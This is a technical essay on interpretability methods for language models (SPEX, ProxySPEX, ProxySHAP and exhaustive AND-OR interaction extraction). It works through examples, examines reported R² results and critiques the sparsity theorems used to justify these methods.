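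Greedy splitting works well when terms are nested. If "never" has an average effect of its own, the procedure will split on "never" and can then detect that the effect of "fails" differs between the branches. It only needs to compare about 300 possible splits at each step, rather than millions of groups. Butler and colleagues cite a proof that trees efficiently learn such "staircase" functions, in which each term adds one unit to the previous term. If the output depended only on the parity of two words, neither word would change the average output, so splitting on either would not improve a greedy tree's fit. Trees do poorly on a synthetic function with this kind of structure.

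Boosting also helps when an output is the sum of several staircases, because different trees can represent different staircases. A random forest fits each tree to the whole output and averages the trees, so every tree has to represent the entire sum. In the paper's tests on film reviews and a synthetic nested function, boosted trees predicted much better than random forests, small neural networks and LASSO.

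Trees need fewer queries than SPEX, probably because the spectrum of an AND interaction is nested. SPEX has to decode each of the eight coefficients of a three-word AND separately, while a single path through a tree can represent all eight.

Butler and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation to choose the number of trees (500, 1,000 or 5,000), the maximum depth (3, 5 or unlimited) and the learning rate, which is the fraction of each new tree's prediction that boosting adds.

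### From a tree to Fourier coefficients

A collection of thousands of trees predicts well but is hard to interpret, so ProxySPEX converts it exactly into a Fourier sum. The procedure comes from *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025), which uses it to compute Shapley values quickly.

The conversion starts at the leaves, where the tree's prediction is a constant. At a split on unit i, let L(S) be a coefficient from the branch where the unit is hidden and R(S) the corresponding coefficient from the branch where it is kept. The combined coefficients are

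$$F(S)=\frac{L(S)+R(S)}{2},\qquad F(S\cup\{i\})=\frac{L(S)-R(S)}{2}$$

A coefficient missing from one branch counts as zero. These formulas hold because the parity function of unit i is +1 in the first branch and −1 in the second.

In the two-word example from the beginning, the output was 0 with both words hidden, −1 with "never" alone, −2 with "fails" alone and 2 with both. A greedy tree splits first on "never". If only one more split is allowed, the best one is on "fails" where "never" is present. The tree then predicts −1 if "never" is hidden (the average of 0 and −2), −1 if only "never" is present, and 2 if both words are present.

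| Set of units | Coefficient in the "fails" branch | Coefficient in the whole tree | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 | (−1 + 0.5)/2 = −0.25 | −0.25 |
| "never" | | (−1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.75 | −0.75 |
| "fails" | (−1 − 2)/2 = −1.5 | (0 − 1.5)/2 = −0.75 | −0.25 |
| both | | (0 + 1.5)/2 = 0.75 | 1.25 |

This tree has an R² of 0.77. Its remaining errors are +1 with both words hidden and −1 with only "fails" visible. A second tree that fits these errors exactly has coefficients of 0.5 for "fails" and 0.5 for the pair. The Fourier expansion of a sum is the sum of the expansions, so adding the two trees' coefficients gives the true values in the last column.

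Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a combination of kept and hidden words, so its coefficients are nested, like those of an AND term. In the example, the pair's coefficient comes with two single-word coefficients of the same size, although the true value for "fails" is much smaller. Nesting in a ProxySPEX surrogate is therefore not evidence that the language model's interactions are nested. The rates above avoid this problem because they come from SPEX.

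The size of the expansion depends mainly on the depth of the trees. Gorji and colleagues give a limit on the order of T·4ᵈ coefficients for T trees of depth d, with each coefficient involving at most d units. At 4ᵈ coefficients per tree, 1,000 trees could have up to 64,000 coefficients at depth 3, about a million at depth 5, and about a billion at depth 10.

### Keeping 200 terms

To get a readable surrogate, ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 are enough to match the R² of the full set of trees. ProxySPEX can then refit these coefficients to the original queries by regression, but Butler and colleagues use the refitted values only if they lower the cross-validation error. Refitting can correct a distortion like the one in the example, where the tree's shape made the coefficient for "fails" too large.

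The version in the SHAP-IQ library uses a different cut-off. According to Thies and colleagues, it keeps the smallest set of coefficients that accounts for 95 per cent of the total squared size, then refits them by ridge regression. If this total excludes the constant, then by Parseval's identity the cut alone would lower a perfect surrogate's R² by at most 0.05. If the total includes the constant, R² could fall further, because the constant would account for most of the total when the output varies little around a large average.

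*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses the same combination of trees and refitting to estimate Shapley values. Only coefficients of odd order affect a Shapley value. In the two-word example, the Shapley value of "never" is −2 × (−0.75) = 1.5, and the pair's coefficient does not affect it. OddSHAP, the paper's method, therefore uses boosted trees to select odd-order interactions, adds all the single units, and estimates their coefficients by Fourier regression. If there are too few queries for the regression, it takes the Shapley values directly from the trees. Leaving out even-order interactions saves work when the aim is one score per word, but it discards every pair, so the result cannot serve as a surrogate for the model's output.

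### Results with fewer queries

In the main comparison, the number of queries is 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n log₂ n, or 4,937 to 19,749 queries for a 300-word text. The formula is a rule of thumb from sparse recovery theory, in which the number of samples needed grows with the number of important terms and the logarithm of the number of candidates. Butler and colleagues assume that the number of important terms is proportional to n. This is one possible growth pattern for long inputs, but the experiments do not test it.

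The baseline is LASSO with one weight per unit, an additive model. These are the improvements in R² of ProxySPEX over LASSO:

| Task and unit | Units per input | Inputs | 2 n log₂ n queries | 4 n log₂ n | 6 n log₂ n | 8 n log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words | 256–512 | 20 | 28% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| DROP, words | 256–512 | 50 | 14% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–128 | 50 | 11% | 16% | 21% | 26% |
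| CLIP, image patches and words | 60–85 | 50 | 4% | 14% | 18% | 20% |

Averaged over the four tasks, ProxySPEX's improvement over LASSO rises from 14 per cent at the smallest budget to 24 per cent at the largest. LASSO levels off because it fits an additive model, which cannot represent interactions however many queries it uses. ProxySPEX's advantage stops growing after the second budget on film reviews, but on HotpotQA it is still growing at the largest budget, which suggests that more queries would improve the surrogate.

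SPEX matches LASSO only at the larger budgets because smaller budgets allow fewer bins per set, which makes its search noisier. The main SPEX experiments used 256 bins per set. With their other settings and 300 words, the query formula allows only 32 bins for 4,937 queries and 128 for 19,749. ProxySPEX can use any number of random masks because they have no minimum set size.

In a separate comparison, Butler and colleagues measured how many queries SPEX and ProxySPEX needed to reach the same R². At three levels of R², SPEX needed 12.8, 10.6 and 8.6 times as many queries as ProxySPEX for DistilBERT on film reviews, and 8.9, 9.0 and 6.7 times as many for CLIP. The often-quoted tenfold saving is a fair summary of these six figures, but they come from the same two models as the nesting rates, and the saving has not been shown for a model that generates text. The time saved is smaller, about threefold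 for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. For a large language model, where each query is slow, the time saved should be closer to the saving in queries.

### The fit on Llama's answers

The improvements in the table are relative, so they don't show how much of the variance is unexplained. In the HotpotQA plots, the last mark on the R² scale is 0.3 and every bar ends below 0.4. A 26 per cent improvement is therefore a difference of at most about 0.08, and LASSO must score below 0.32. Most of the variation in Llama's answers to these questions remains unexplained at every budget tested.

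Scaling the additive scores from the SPEX experiments by ProxySPEX's improvement over LASSO gives rough estimates for the other tasks. On reviews of 256 to 511 words, an additive score of 0.62 and an improvement of 31 per cent would put ProxySPEX at about 0.81. On DROP passages of the same length, 0.44 and 19 per cent would give about 0.52. These estimates assume that LASSO scores the same as the earlier additive model. On HotpotQA, LASSO's score clearly differs from the 0.53 that the additive model scored for 64 to 127 sentences in the SPEX experiments.

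The smaller number of queries is unlikely to explain that drop. With 100 sentences and about 5,300 queries, errors in the weights would lower R² by only about 0.01. The set of questions or the value function might be different. The main text describes the value function as the perplexity of the original answer, while an appendix describes it as the log-perplexity. Log-perplexity is the average log-probability per token with the sign reversed, so it would give the same R² as the SPEX value function. Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, so it gives much more weight to masks that make the answer very unlikely. An additive model could easily fit one scale better than the other.

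The paper is also inconsistent about which language model was used. The main text names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, but the appendix says that both tasks used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 8-bit weights. The appendix is more likely to be right because it describes the set-up in more detail, and its model, 8-bit storage and prompt instruction all match the SPEX experiments. The 8B model also appears in another experiment in the same paper, which could be how its name got into the main text. Since the paper doesn't confirm which model was used, these results should not count as evidence that the SPEX findings extend to a larger Llama model.

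### Finding influential units

Butler and colleagues repeat the removal test from the SPEX paper, again with three to seven units. There are about 40 trillion ways to choose seven words out of 300, but an integer-programming solver can handle the choice because the surrogate has only a few hundred AND terms. On all four tasks, removing the units chosen by ProxySPEX changes the output more than removing those chosen by LASSO. SPEX beats LASSO only on film reviews, where the budget was large enough for its search.

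The size of the changes is hard to interpret. The changes are between 4 and 7 times the output on the full text for DROP, but only about 5 to 25 per cent of it for HotpotQA. If that output is a log-perplexity, it is close to zero whenever the model is confident in its answer, so even a modest change gives a large ratio.

On their conference poster, Butler and colleagues also report results for very small query budgets, as low as a quarter of n log₂ n, or about 620 queries for 300 words. They count how many of the ten units with the highest Shapley values each method finds. ProxySPEX finds more of them than KernelSHAP, a standard estimator of Shapley values, on film reviews and with CLIP. So trees can be useful even for single-word scores when few queries are available.

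Because ProxySPEX works with random masks, it can reuse data collected by others. In one case study, the units are the 50,000 images used to train an image classifier, and each query is a complete retraining on a random half of them. An earlier project had done 300,000 such retrainings. ProxySPEX found pairs of near-duplicate images whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, as well as pairs that strengthened each other.

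In another case study, the units are 96 attention heads, components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that combine information from different positions in the text. The value function is the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with some of the heads switched off. Single heads account for 80 per cent of the surrogate's squared coefficients in the first three layers, 67 per cent in three middle layers and 51 per cent in the last three. Without the surrogate's R², it is unclear how well these shares describe the model. They concern parts of the network, so they cannot be combined with the results on words and sentences.

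### Deeper trees and direct extraction

The number of Fourier coefficients limits how deep the trees in ProxySPEX can be. ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, removes this limit by calculating interactions directly from the leaves. A leaf j has a value cⱼ, a set Rⱼ of units that the mask must keep and a set Lⱼ of units that it must hide. For AND interactions, the formula is

$$I(S)=\sum_{j:\;R_j\subseteq S\subseteq R_j\cup L_j}(-1)^{|S\cap L_j|}\,c_j$$

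In the two-split tree, two leaves contribute to the pair "never" and "fails". The leaf that requires both words contributes its value of 2. The leaf that requires "never" and excludes "fails" has a value of −1, but its sign is reversed, so it contributes +1. The total of 3 matches the Fourier calculation, (−2)² × 0.75.

Thies and colleagues derive similar formulas for a wide range of interaction measures, including *Shapley interactions*, which average the joint effect of a group over different selections of the other units. For a given group, the computation time is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. The saving depends on computing only low-order interactions. A path with 20 splits contains 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, but about a million subsets of all sizes, so listing every interaction would still be slow.

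On nine tabular datasets, direct extraction was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as the Fourier route, depending on the dataset and the depth of the trees. The exception was third-order interactions in trees of depth 3, where the Fourier route was sometimes slightly faster. Direct extraction saves computing time after the queries, but the queries take the same amount of computing with either method.

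ProxySHAP can also correct for the difference between the trees and the model. Interactions are additive across functions, so for a group S

$$\phi_S(f)=\phi_S(\hat f)+\phi_S(f-\hat f)$$

where φ_S is the chosen interaction measure. ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly from the trees and estimates the second from the errors on the queries it already has. The estimate becomes noisier as inputs grow. For Shapley interactions of order k, the bound on its variance is proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of queries. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 units, or when the number of queries is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For triples in a 300-word text, that means far more than 90,000 queries. On long prompts, ProxySHAP therefore has to rely on the uncorrected trees.

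### What the ProxySHAP tests cover

Thies and colleagues test ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, but only one is a language task. It uses DistilBERT on film reviews with 14 units, few enough to run all 16,384 masks. Three datasets have more than 1,000 units (1,024, 1,617 and 1,776), but all three are tables of numbers, and the model being explained is itself a collection of boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that trees are naturally good at approximating other trees. The largest inputs that combine text with a neural network are the 60 to 72 image patches and text tokens in their CLIP experiments. ProxySHAP has therefore not been tested on a text of several hundred words.

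These tests mostly measure accuracy as the squared error against the exact interactions, relative to the total squared size of those interactions. ProxySHAP generally has a lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ is sometimes better for pairs when there are about 30 units and many queries. The comparison slightly disadvantages ProxySPEX because both tree methods use the default settings of the XGBoost software package, with 100 trees of depth 6, whereas Butler and colleagues tune these settings and use at least 500 trees. Using 2,000 trees of depth 3 improved ProxySHAP, but not ProxySPEX, on inputs with more than 1,000 units.

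Part of the difference comes from truncation. When Thies and colleagues let ProxySPEX keep more coefficients, its estimates moved closer to those of ProxySHAP. The 200 terms that suffice for predicting masked outputs may be too few to measure each interaction accurately. For example, a pair's Shapley interaction is a weighted sum of its own Fourier coefficient and those of all larger groups of even size that contain it. Many of these coefficients may be too small to matter for R² but large enough together to change the sum.

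Keeping everything, however, means the list is no longer short. A tree of depth 3 can contain up to ten pairs, so 2,000 such trees could assign a non-zero value to 20,000 of the 44,850 pairs in a 300-word text.

Exact interactions are not available for CLIP, so Thies and colleagues report an R², and ProxySHAP reaches a given score with far fewer queries than ProxySPEX. Their formula divides the squared error by the total squared output instead of the variance, so a surrogate can raise its score just by predicting the average. If the average output is twice as large as its standard deviation, a constant prediction of that average would score 0.8 by this formula and 0 by the definition in the SPEX papers, so these scores cannot be compared with the R² values for SPEX and ProxySPEX.

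## Exhaustive extraction on a few units of a prompt

Three papers from 2026 test sparsity differently, mostly on newer open language models than those in the SPEX experiments. The researchers choose a handful of words from a prompt, leave the rest of the text visible, and run the model on every mask of the chosen words. They can then calculate every interaction among those words directly, without a search that might miss some, but this covers only a small part of a long prompt.

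### From a prompt to a list of terms

Lou and colleagues use ten words per prompt. In longer prompts, they first set aside articles, prepositions and other words with little meaning of their own, then choose ten of the remaining words at random. One graphics processor can run all the masks in two batches.

The value function is the log-odds of a single next token, so the researchers have to choose which token to explain. Lou and colleagues compare pairs of models, so they rank all candidate tokens in each model and take the one with the lowest sum of ranks across the two. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, from May, uses the first token of the response. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, from August, uses the correct answer to a question, even if the model would choose another.

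The next step is the usual split into an AND part and an OR part:

$$u_{\mathrm{and}}(S)=\tfrac12\big(f(S)-\varepsilon_S\big)+\gamma_S,\qquad u_{\mathrm{or}}(S)=\tfrac12\big(f(S)-\varepsilon_S\big)-\gamma_S$$

The optimiser sets γ and the noise terms ε to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR terms. Each ε can be at most 1 per cent of the *full change*, the difference between the output on the full prompt and the output with all the chosen words hidden. Even these small adjustments can remove large terms. The AND term for all ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 values, so adjustments within the limit can change it by up to five times the full change. On every mask, the terms still add up to the model's output to within 1 per cent of the full change.

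The best split is not always unique. The example of "never" and "fails", with its outputs of 0, −1, −2 and 2, has two equally good ones. A single word's AND and OR terms are active on the same masks, so the table combines them:

| Split | "never" | "fails" | Both words present (AND) | At least one present (OR) | Sum of absolute sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND terms only | −1 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
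| OR terms only | 4 | 3 | 0 | −5 | 12 |
| Mixed, first solution | 0 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 6 |
| Mixed, second solution | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 6 |

All four lists reproduce the outputs exactly. Both mixed lists reach the smallest possible sum, 6, and so does any weighted average of the two, so whether "never" has no effect of its own or a positive one depends on where the optimiser stops. The mixed lists have three terms, as many as the AND list, because the optimiser minimises the total size of the terms, not their number.

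### The matching tests

The sum of all the terms matches any set of outputs by construction, so the test is informative only when the researchers drop most of the terms and check whether the rest still predict the output on every mask.

| Paper | Models and texts | Chosen units | Important terms | Evidence of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (May) | Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B on Reddit comments, Qwen2.5-3B on legal questions, Gemma-3-4B on general instructions | a sample of words | typically 50 to 150 | plots of outputs, histogram of errors |
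| Lou and colleagues (June) | 16 models, including Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, on sentences from financial texts and Wikipedia | 10 words | typically 50 to 150 | plots of outputs |
| *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (August) | 50 models with up to 72 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from ARC and MMLU | words of the question and the answer options | top 3 or 5 per cent | plots of outputs |

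The May and June papers check sparsity on 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset. Neither reports an R² for the match, and the August paper describes its matching error as "minimal".

The May paper gives no fixed number of units. In one of its examples, a sentence about wearing face masks in public, the terms involve ten words and phrases. The August paper illustrates its method with a question about which animal does not lay eggs. The nine words of the question and the four options make 13 units, with 8,192 masks and 16,384 possible terms. The top 3 per cent would be about 490 terms and the top 5 per cent about 820. These lists are much shorter than the table of outputs, but still too long to take in at a glance.

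Keeping a fixed percentage of the largest terms also explains some of the variance in any set of outputs. If the 8,192 outputs were random noise, the 490 largest Fourier coefficients would explain about 32 per cent of the variance, and the 820 largest about 44 per cent. The AND-OR expansion would give different figures, but the principle is the same. A "minimal" error presumably means a much better fit than this, and reporting R² alongside the R² for noise would show how much better.

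The August paper's test is the clearest of the three because it states how many terms it keeps. The May paper's histogram of errors is concentrated around zero, but the text does not specify whether the sum includes all the terms or only the important ones. If it includes all of them, the noise allowance would keep the errors below 1 per cent of the full change anyway. Lou and colleagues' plots also do not show which of the two sums was used.

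The errors in the histogram are fractions of the full change, which makes them hard to compare with R². If ten words each contribute a tenth of the full change, without interactions, the output's standard deviation over all masks is 16 per cent of the full change. A surrogate whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 per cent would then have an R² of 0.90. With 300 words contributing equally, the output's standard deviation falls to 2.9 per cent, and the same errors would give an R² of −2. An error that is small compared with the full change is therefore good evidence of a close fit at ten units, but may be no evidence of one at 300.

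The sparsity plots need similar care. In both the May and June papers, the researchers pool the interactions from 20 prompts, divide them by the largest, and sort them by size. The curves fall steeply and soon come close to zero. Part of the fall could be due to differences between prompts. If one prompt had an interaction of size 10 and the other 19 had none above 1, everything from those 19 prompts would appear at or below 0.1, even if each had many interactions of similar size. Scaling each prompt's interactions separately would avoid this.

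### The theorem on sparsity

All three papers support the expectation of sparsity with a theorem from *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The theorem gives three conditions under which a neural network has only a few important AND interactions on an input. To state them, let ū(m) be the average of f(S) − f(∅) over all masks that keep exactly m units.

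The first condition is that the network has no interactions above some order M. The second is that ū(m) rises as m increases, so that on average the model becomes more confident as it sees more of the input. The third limits how quickly confidence falls when units are hidden:

$$\bar u(m')\ \ge\ \left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^{p}\bar u(m)\qquad\text{for } m'\le m$$

The constant p is positive. If p = 1, half the units produce at least half of the full change on average, and if p = 2, they produce at least a quarter.

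These conditions restrict the sums of interactions, as a short calculation shows. Let Aₖ be the sum of all AND interactions of order k. A random choice of m units out of n contains any particular group of k units with a probability equal to the ratio of two binomial coefficients, so

$$\bar u(m)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,A_k$$

Suppose M = 2, and let V = ū(n) be the full change. Because ū goes from 0 to V without ever decreasing, the sum of all pair interactions must lie between −V and V, whether there are 45 pairs or 44,850. If all pair interactions have the same sign, at most 100 of them can be larger in magnitude than 1 per cent of V, regardless of prompt length.

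The result is different if an interaction counts as important when it exceeds some multiple of ū(1), the average effect of a single unit on an otherwise hidden input. Setting m′ = 1 and m = n in the third condition gives V ≤ nᵖ ū(1). The maximum number of important interactions then grows in proportion to nᵖ, provided that M is small compared with n. The last column of the table assumes a maximum of 100 at ten units, which is in the middle of the range that the May and June papers report:

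| p | nᵖ at 10 units | nᵖ at 500 units | Maximum at 500 units if it is 100 at 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 11,180 | about 35,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 million | 12.5 million |

All these numbers are negligible next to the 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ groups that 500 units can form, and in that sense the theorem predicts sparsity. The actual number of interactions could also be far below the maximum. But a list of up to 5,000 interactions may be too long to read. With p = 2, the maximum is higher than 124,750, the total number of pairs among 500 units, so it doesn't limit the number of interacting pairs.

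The calculation above gets from a sum to a number of interactions only if all pair interactions have the same sign. The three conditions don't ensure this, because they involve only averages, in which positive and negative interactions cancel. For example, suppose each of 300 words adds V/300 to the output, and every pair of words has an interaction of 0.005V, positive for half the pairs and negative for the other half. The pair interactions sum to zero, so ū(m) is mV/300, and all three conditions hold with M = 2 and p = 1. Yet there are 44,850 pair interactions of equal size, all larger than the single-word terms. If the signs are arranged at random, a Fourier surrogate with every single-word term would need about 31,000 pair terms to reach an R² of 0.9.

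A useful bound therefore also needs a limit on cancellation, and the 2026 papers report a lot of it. Lou and colleagues measure cancellation by dividing the absolute value of the sum of the interactions by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all the interactions have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. It is low for interactions found in only one of two models, which are the majority. In the May paper, it is close to 0 for the interactions that disappear during fine-tuning.

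It is also uncertain how often language models meet the conditions. The first condition assumes a maximum order, so the theorem is not evidence that interactions are low-order. The May paper justifies this assumption by arguing that a well-trained network is unlikely to learn extremely high-order patterns. The second condition may fail in the August paper's experiments when the model gives a wrong answer, since seeing more of the question could then make the correct answer less likely. The third fails even for some very sparse outputs. If the only interaction is an AND between two words, one word alone has no effect, so ū(1) is 0 while ū(2) is positive, and no value of p satisfies the inequality. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so this example doesn't contradict the theorem.

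The August paper points out that an OR term becomes an AND term if kept and hidden units change places, so the theorem covers the OR part of the output only if its conditions also hold after the exchange. Hiding only a few words of a complete prompt would then have to produce a noticeable part of the full change. A prompt that states the same fact three times could violate this condition.

### The case for extending the results to long prompts

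The May paper argues that a language model usually relies on only a few text segments to make a prediction, so fewer than ten are often enough to explain it. If this is true, prompt length hardly matters, because an experimenter could choose the few relevant segments of a 300-word text, run the model on every masked combination of them, and ignore the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences strongly affect a given statement, even in long contexts, which supports this argument.

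The method also keeps most of the prompt intact. If ten words of a 300-word text are units, even the most heavily masked version contains 290 words. Interactions measured this close to the original prompt are more relevant to explaining the response to it than those measured on half-masked text.

Comparisons between models give the strongest evidence that the extracted terms are more than a product of the optimisation. Lou and colleagues extract interactions from two models for the same prompt and next token, and count an interaction as shared if it is important in both and has the same sign. They find 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that are not shared. Two random lists of 80 terms from the 2,046 possible ones would have one or two terms in common with the same sign. The lower end of the range is therefore close to chance and the upper end is far above it, although chance overlap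 would be somewhat higher if low-order terms are over-represented in both models. The shared interactions are also stronger on average and involve fewer words.

Among the more capable models in the study, shared interactions account for 61 to 77 per cent of the score. This percentage is based on the absolute values of two sums, one over the shared interactions and one over the others. Interactions that cancel on the full prompt therefore contribute little to it, and Lou and colleagues describe them as similar to noise, but they can still matter for other masks. Suppose one pair of words has an interaction of +1 and another pair has −1. They sum to 0 on the full prompt, but exactly one of the two is active in three eighths of all masks, and a surrogate that omits both would be wrong on those masks. A few shared terms could explain most of the score on the full prompt and still be a poor surrogate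 for the model's behaviour over all masks.

As a second comparison, the May paper tracks the interactions during supervised fine-tuning, which trains models on example responses. Within about the first 1,000 training steps, many high-order, mutually cancelling interactions disappear, while a small set of mostly low-order interactions persists throughout. In most cases, more than half of the persistent interactions, weighted by size, also appear in a second model. The persistent interactions also predict the correct token in test examples better than those that disappear. Arbitrary by-products of the extraction would be unlikely to follow such a regular pattern.

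This is good evidence that some short lists describe real regularities, but it doesn't establish that ten words are enough to explain the response to a long prompt. The May paper refers to extensive experiments supporting that claim but gives no figures for it. One test would be to compare the effect of hiding the ten words with that of hiding the whole prompt. The two effects should be similar if the ten words account for most of the response. The result would depend on which words are chosen, and Lou and colleagues choose meaningful words at random, a method not designed to find the most influential ones. Their prompts are also only the beginnings of single sentences.

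### Interactions with the fixed text

The words that stay visible still affect the results. Let A be the set of chosen words and B all the others. The experiment measures f(S ∪ B) for every subset S of A. Expanding this output in AND terms gives, for each non-empty S,

$$I_A(S)=\sum_{R\subseteq B} I(S\cup R)$$

where I is an AND interaction of the whole prompt and I_A is the one that the experiment measures. Each measured term is therefore the sum of a whole-prompt term and all the terms that add fixed words to it. In the two-word example, keeping "fails" visible changes the measured term for "never" from −1 to −1 + 5 = 4.

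When the units are ten words of a 300-word prompt and the other 290 words are always present, each measured term combines 2²⁹⁰ terms of the whole prompt. An interaction that appears to involve two words may also depend on fifty of the words that were always present. The measured order is therefore a lower bound on the order in the whole prompt, so finding mostly low-order terms among ten words does not show that the response to the whole prompt is low-order.

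An OR interaction that includes a fixed word is active in every mask, so it becomes part of the constant and cannot be detected. If a chosen word repeats information in the fixed text, hiding that word may have no effect, and the word will then appear irrelevant.

Fixing most of the words in a prompt never adds a term to a list of AND and OR terms that reproduces the output for the whole prompt. It shortens some AND terms, merges others and turns some OR terms into constants. The shortest exact list for ten words therefore cannot be longer than the one for the whole prompt. If ten words need 80 terms, the whole prompt needs at least 80 and might need 80,000. Extraction from a few units cannot establish that a long prompt is sparse, because that requires an upper limit on the number of terms and extraction gives only a lower one.

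Testing more selections of ten words would improve coverage slowly, because each selection contains only 45 of the 44,850 pairs in a 300-word text, or 0.1 per cent. An extraction that found important interactions in 5 of the 45 pairs would be consistent with very different totals for the whole text. If the ten words were a random sample, a simple projection would give about 5,000 such pairs. If they were the only relevant words, the total would be 5.

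The August paper shows that the fixed text can strongly influence the terms. Its units are the words of multiple-choice questions, and the fixed text is the template around them, with headings such as "Answers:". The researchers use five versions of this template that differ only in capitalization and punctuation. In one example, changing the template barely affects the interaction between "lay" and "eggs", which goes from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" goes from 0.52 to −0.06.

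Across the samples where the new template changed the model's answer, about half of the important interactions switched sign. Only 2.7 to 6.8 per cent kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their original size. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The list of interactions therefore depends on the exact wording of the fixed text, including parts irrelevant to the question.

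Some of this instability may come from the split rather than from interactions with the template, since different solutions can have the same total size. AND terms are also sensitive to small changes in the outputs, which adds to the instability. If a new template changes each output independently by about 0.01, an interaction among nine words changes by about 0.23, while a pair interaction changes by about 0.02. The August paper does find that high-order interactions are the least stable. Running the extraction twice on the same outputs, with different starting values for the optimiser, would show how much of the instability comes from the split alone.

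### Larger units instead of fixed text

Lou and colleagues mention that phrases or sentences can also serve as units. If the units are large enough, the test can cover the whole prompt. An experimenter could divide a 300-word text into ten passages of about 30 words and run all 1,024 masks with nothing held fixed. An exact R² would then be easy to calculate for any number of terms. The result would describe only interactions between passages, because interactions within a passage would be counted as part of that passage's single-unit effect.

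The SPEX experiments come close to this design with HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, which include every sentence of the context. Groups of up to four sentences left about 16 per cent of the variance unexplained, so having few units does not by itself ensure a simple output.

For longer inputs, all three papers cite SPEX and ProxySPEX as ways to avoid running the model on every mask. Lou and colleagues explain that such methods reduce computation by relying on only a few interactions usually being important. That assumption still needs testing for a prompt of several hundred words, and a surrogate's R² on fresh masks tests it more directly than a list of terms for ten words does.

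## Why part of the output is not reconstructed

The SPEX surrogates leave 29 per cent of the variance unexplained on the longest film reviews, 37 to 43 per cent on HotpotQA inputs of 32 sentences or more, and 33 to 52 per cent on DROP passages. The output may have no short formula, or the search may have missed one. The published scores show which explanation is right for some film reviews but not for Llama's answers, and the experiments do not measure how much each possible cause contributes to the gap. Most of these causes could be tested with queries that experimenters have already run or could easily run.

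### Terms too small to detect

The missing variance could consist of many small terms. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs with signs attached, so an estimate from N random masks has a sampling error. Thies and colleagues prove an exact formula for the variance of such estimates under any way of drawing the masks. If every mask is equally likely, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat F(T)\big)=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\overline{f^2}-F(T)^2\Big)$$

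where the bar denotes the average over all masks. Subtracting the average output first replaces this average by the output's variance σ². The standard error of a small coefficient is then about σ/√N. (The masks should be uniform. ProxySHAP by default draws all mask sizes equally often, which for 300 units can make the variance of a Fourier coefficient about ten times as large.)

The longest reviews had 43,008 queries, which gives each coefficient a standard error of about 0.5 per cent of σ. A coefficient's share of the variance is its square divided by σ², so a coefficient of three standard errors accounts for only 0.02 per cent of the variance. A search through all pairs needs a stricter threshold, because a review of 1,500 words has 1.1 million pairs, and about 3,000 of them would exceed three standard errors by chance, while fewer than one would exceed five.

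SPEX has a higher detection limit because it must identify each term from the signs in a noisy bin. With 29 per cent of the variance unexplained and 256 bins, the interference in each bin has a standard deviation of about 0.034σ. The table gives the estimated size, based on this figure, at which a term has an even chance of detection. The SPEX rows assume 55 shifts, decoding from signs alone, and three independent sets of masks.

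| Search with 43,008 queries | Share of the variance at the detection limit | Terms of that size that add up to 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks, three standard errors | 0.02% | 1,400 |
| Random masks, five standard errors | 0.06% | 500 |
| SPEX, single words | 0.16% | 180 |
| SPEX, pairs | 0.19% | 150 |
| SPEX, groups of five | 0.41% | 70 |

The last column gives minimum numbers, because it would take more terms if they were smaller. The SPEX rows are approximate because soft decoding recovers some terms below the limit, while the check on each decoded group rejects some above it. The missing 29 per cent could consist of only 150 pairs, about twice as many terms as the surrogate has, or of a million tiny ones.

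Some of the missing variance probably comes from single words. In the longest reviews, single words account for 59 per cent of the variance. If 1,500 words shared this equally, each would account for 0.04 per cent, far below the SPEX limit. An additive regression keeps these weak effects because it gives every word a weight without having to detect it first. Refitting the SPEX terms together with all the single words would therefore be an easy improvement, and the rise in R² would measure how much of the gap came from single words.

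The total for pairs can be measured without identifying a single pair. Let e be the surrogate's error on a fresh mask, and let h be the number of units on which two random masks S and S′ differ. Then

$$\sum_{|T|=2}\big(F(T)-\hat F(T)\big)^2=\mathbb{E}\left[e(S)\,e(S')\,\frac{(n-2h)^2-n}{2}\right]$$

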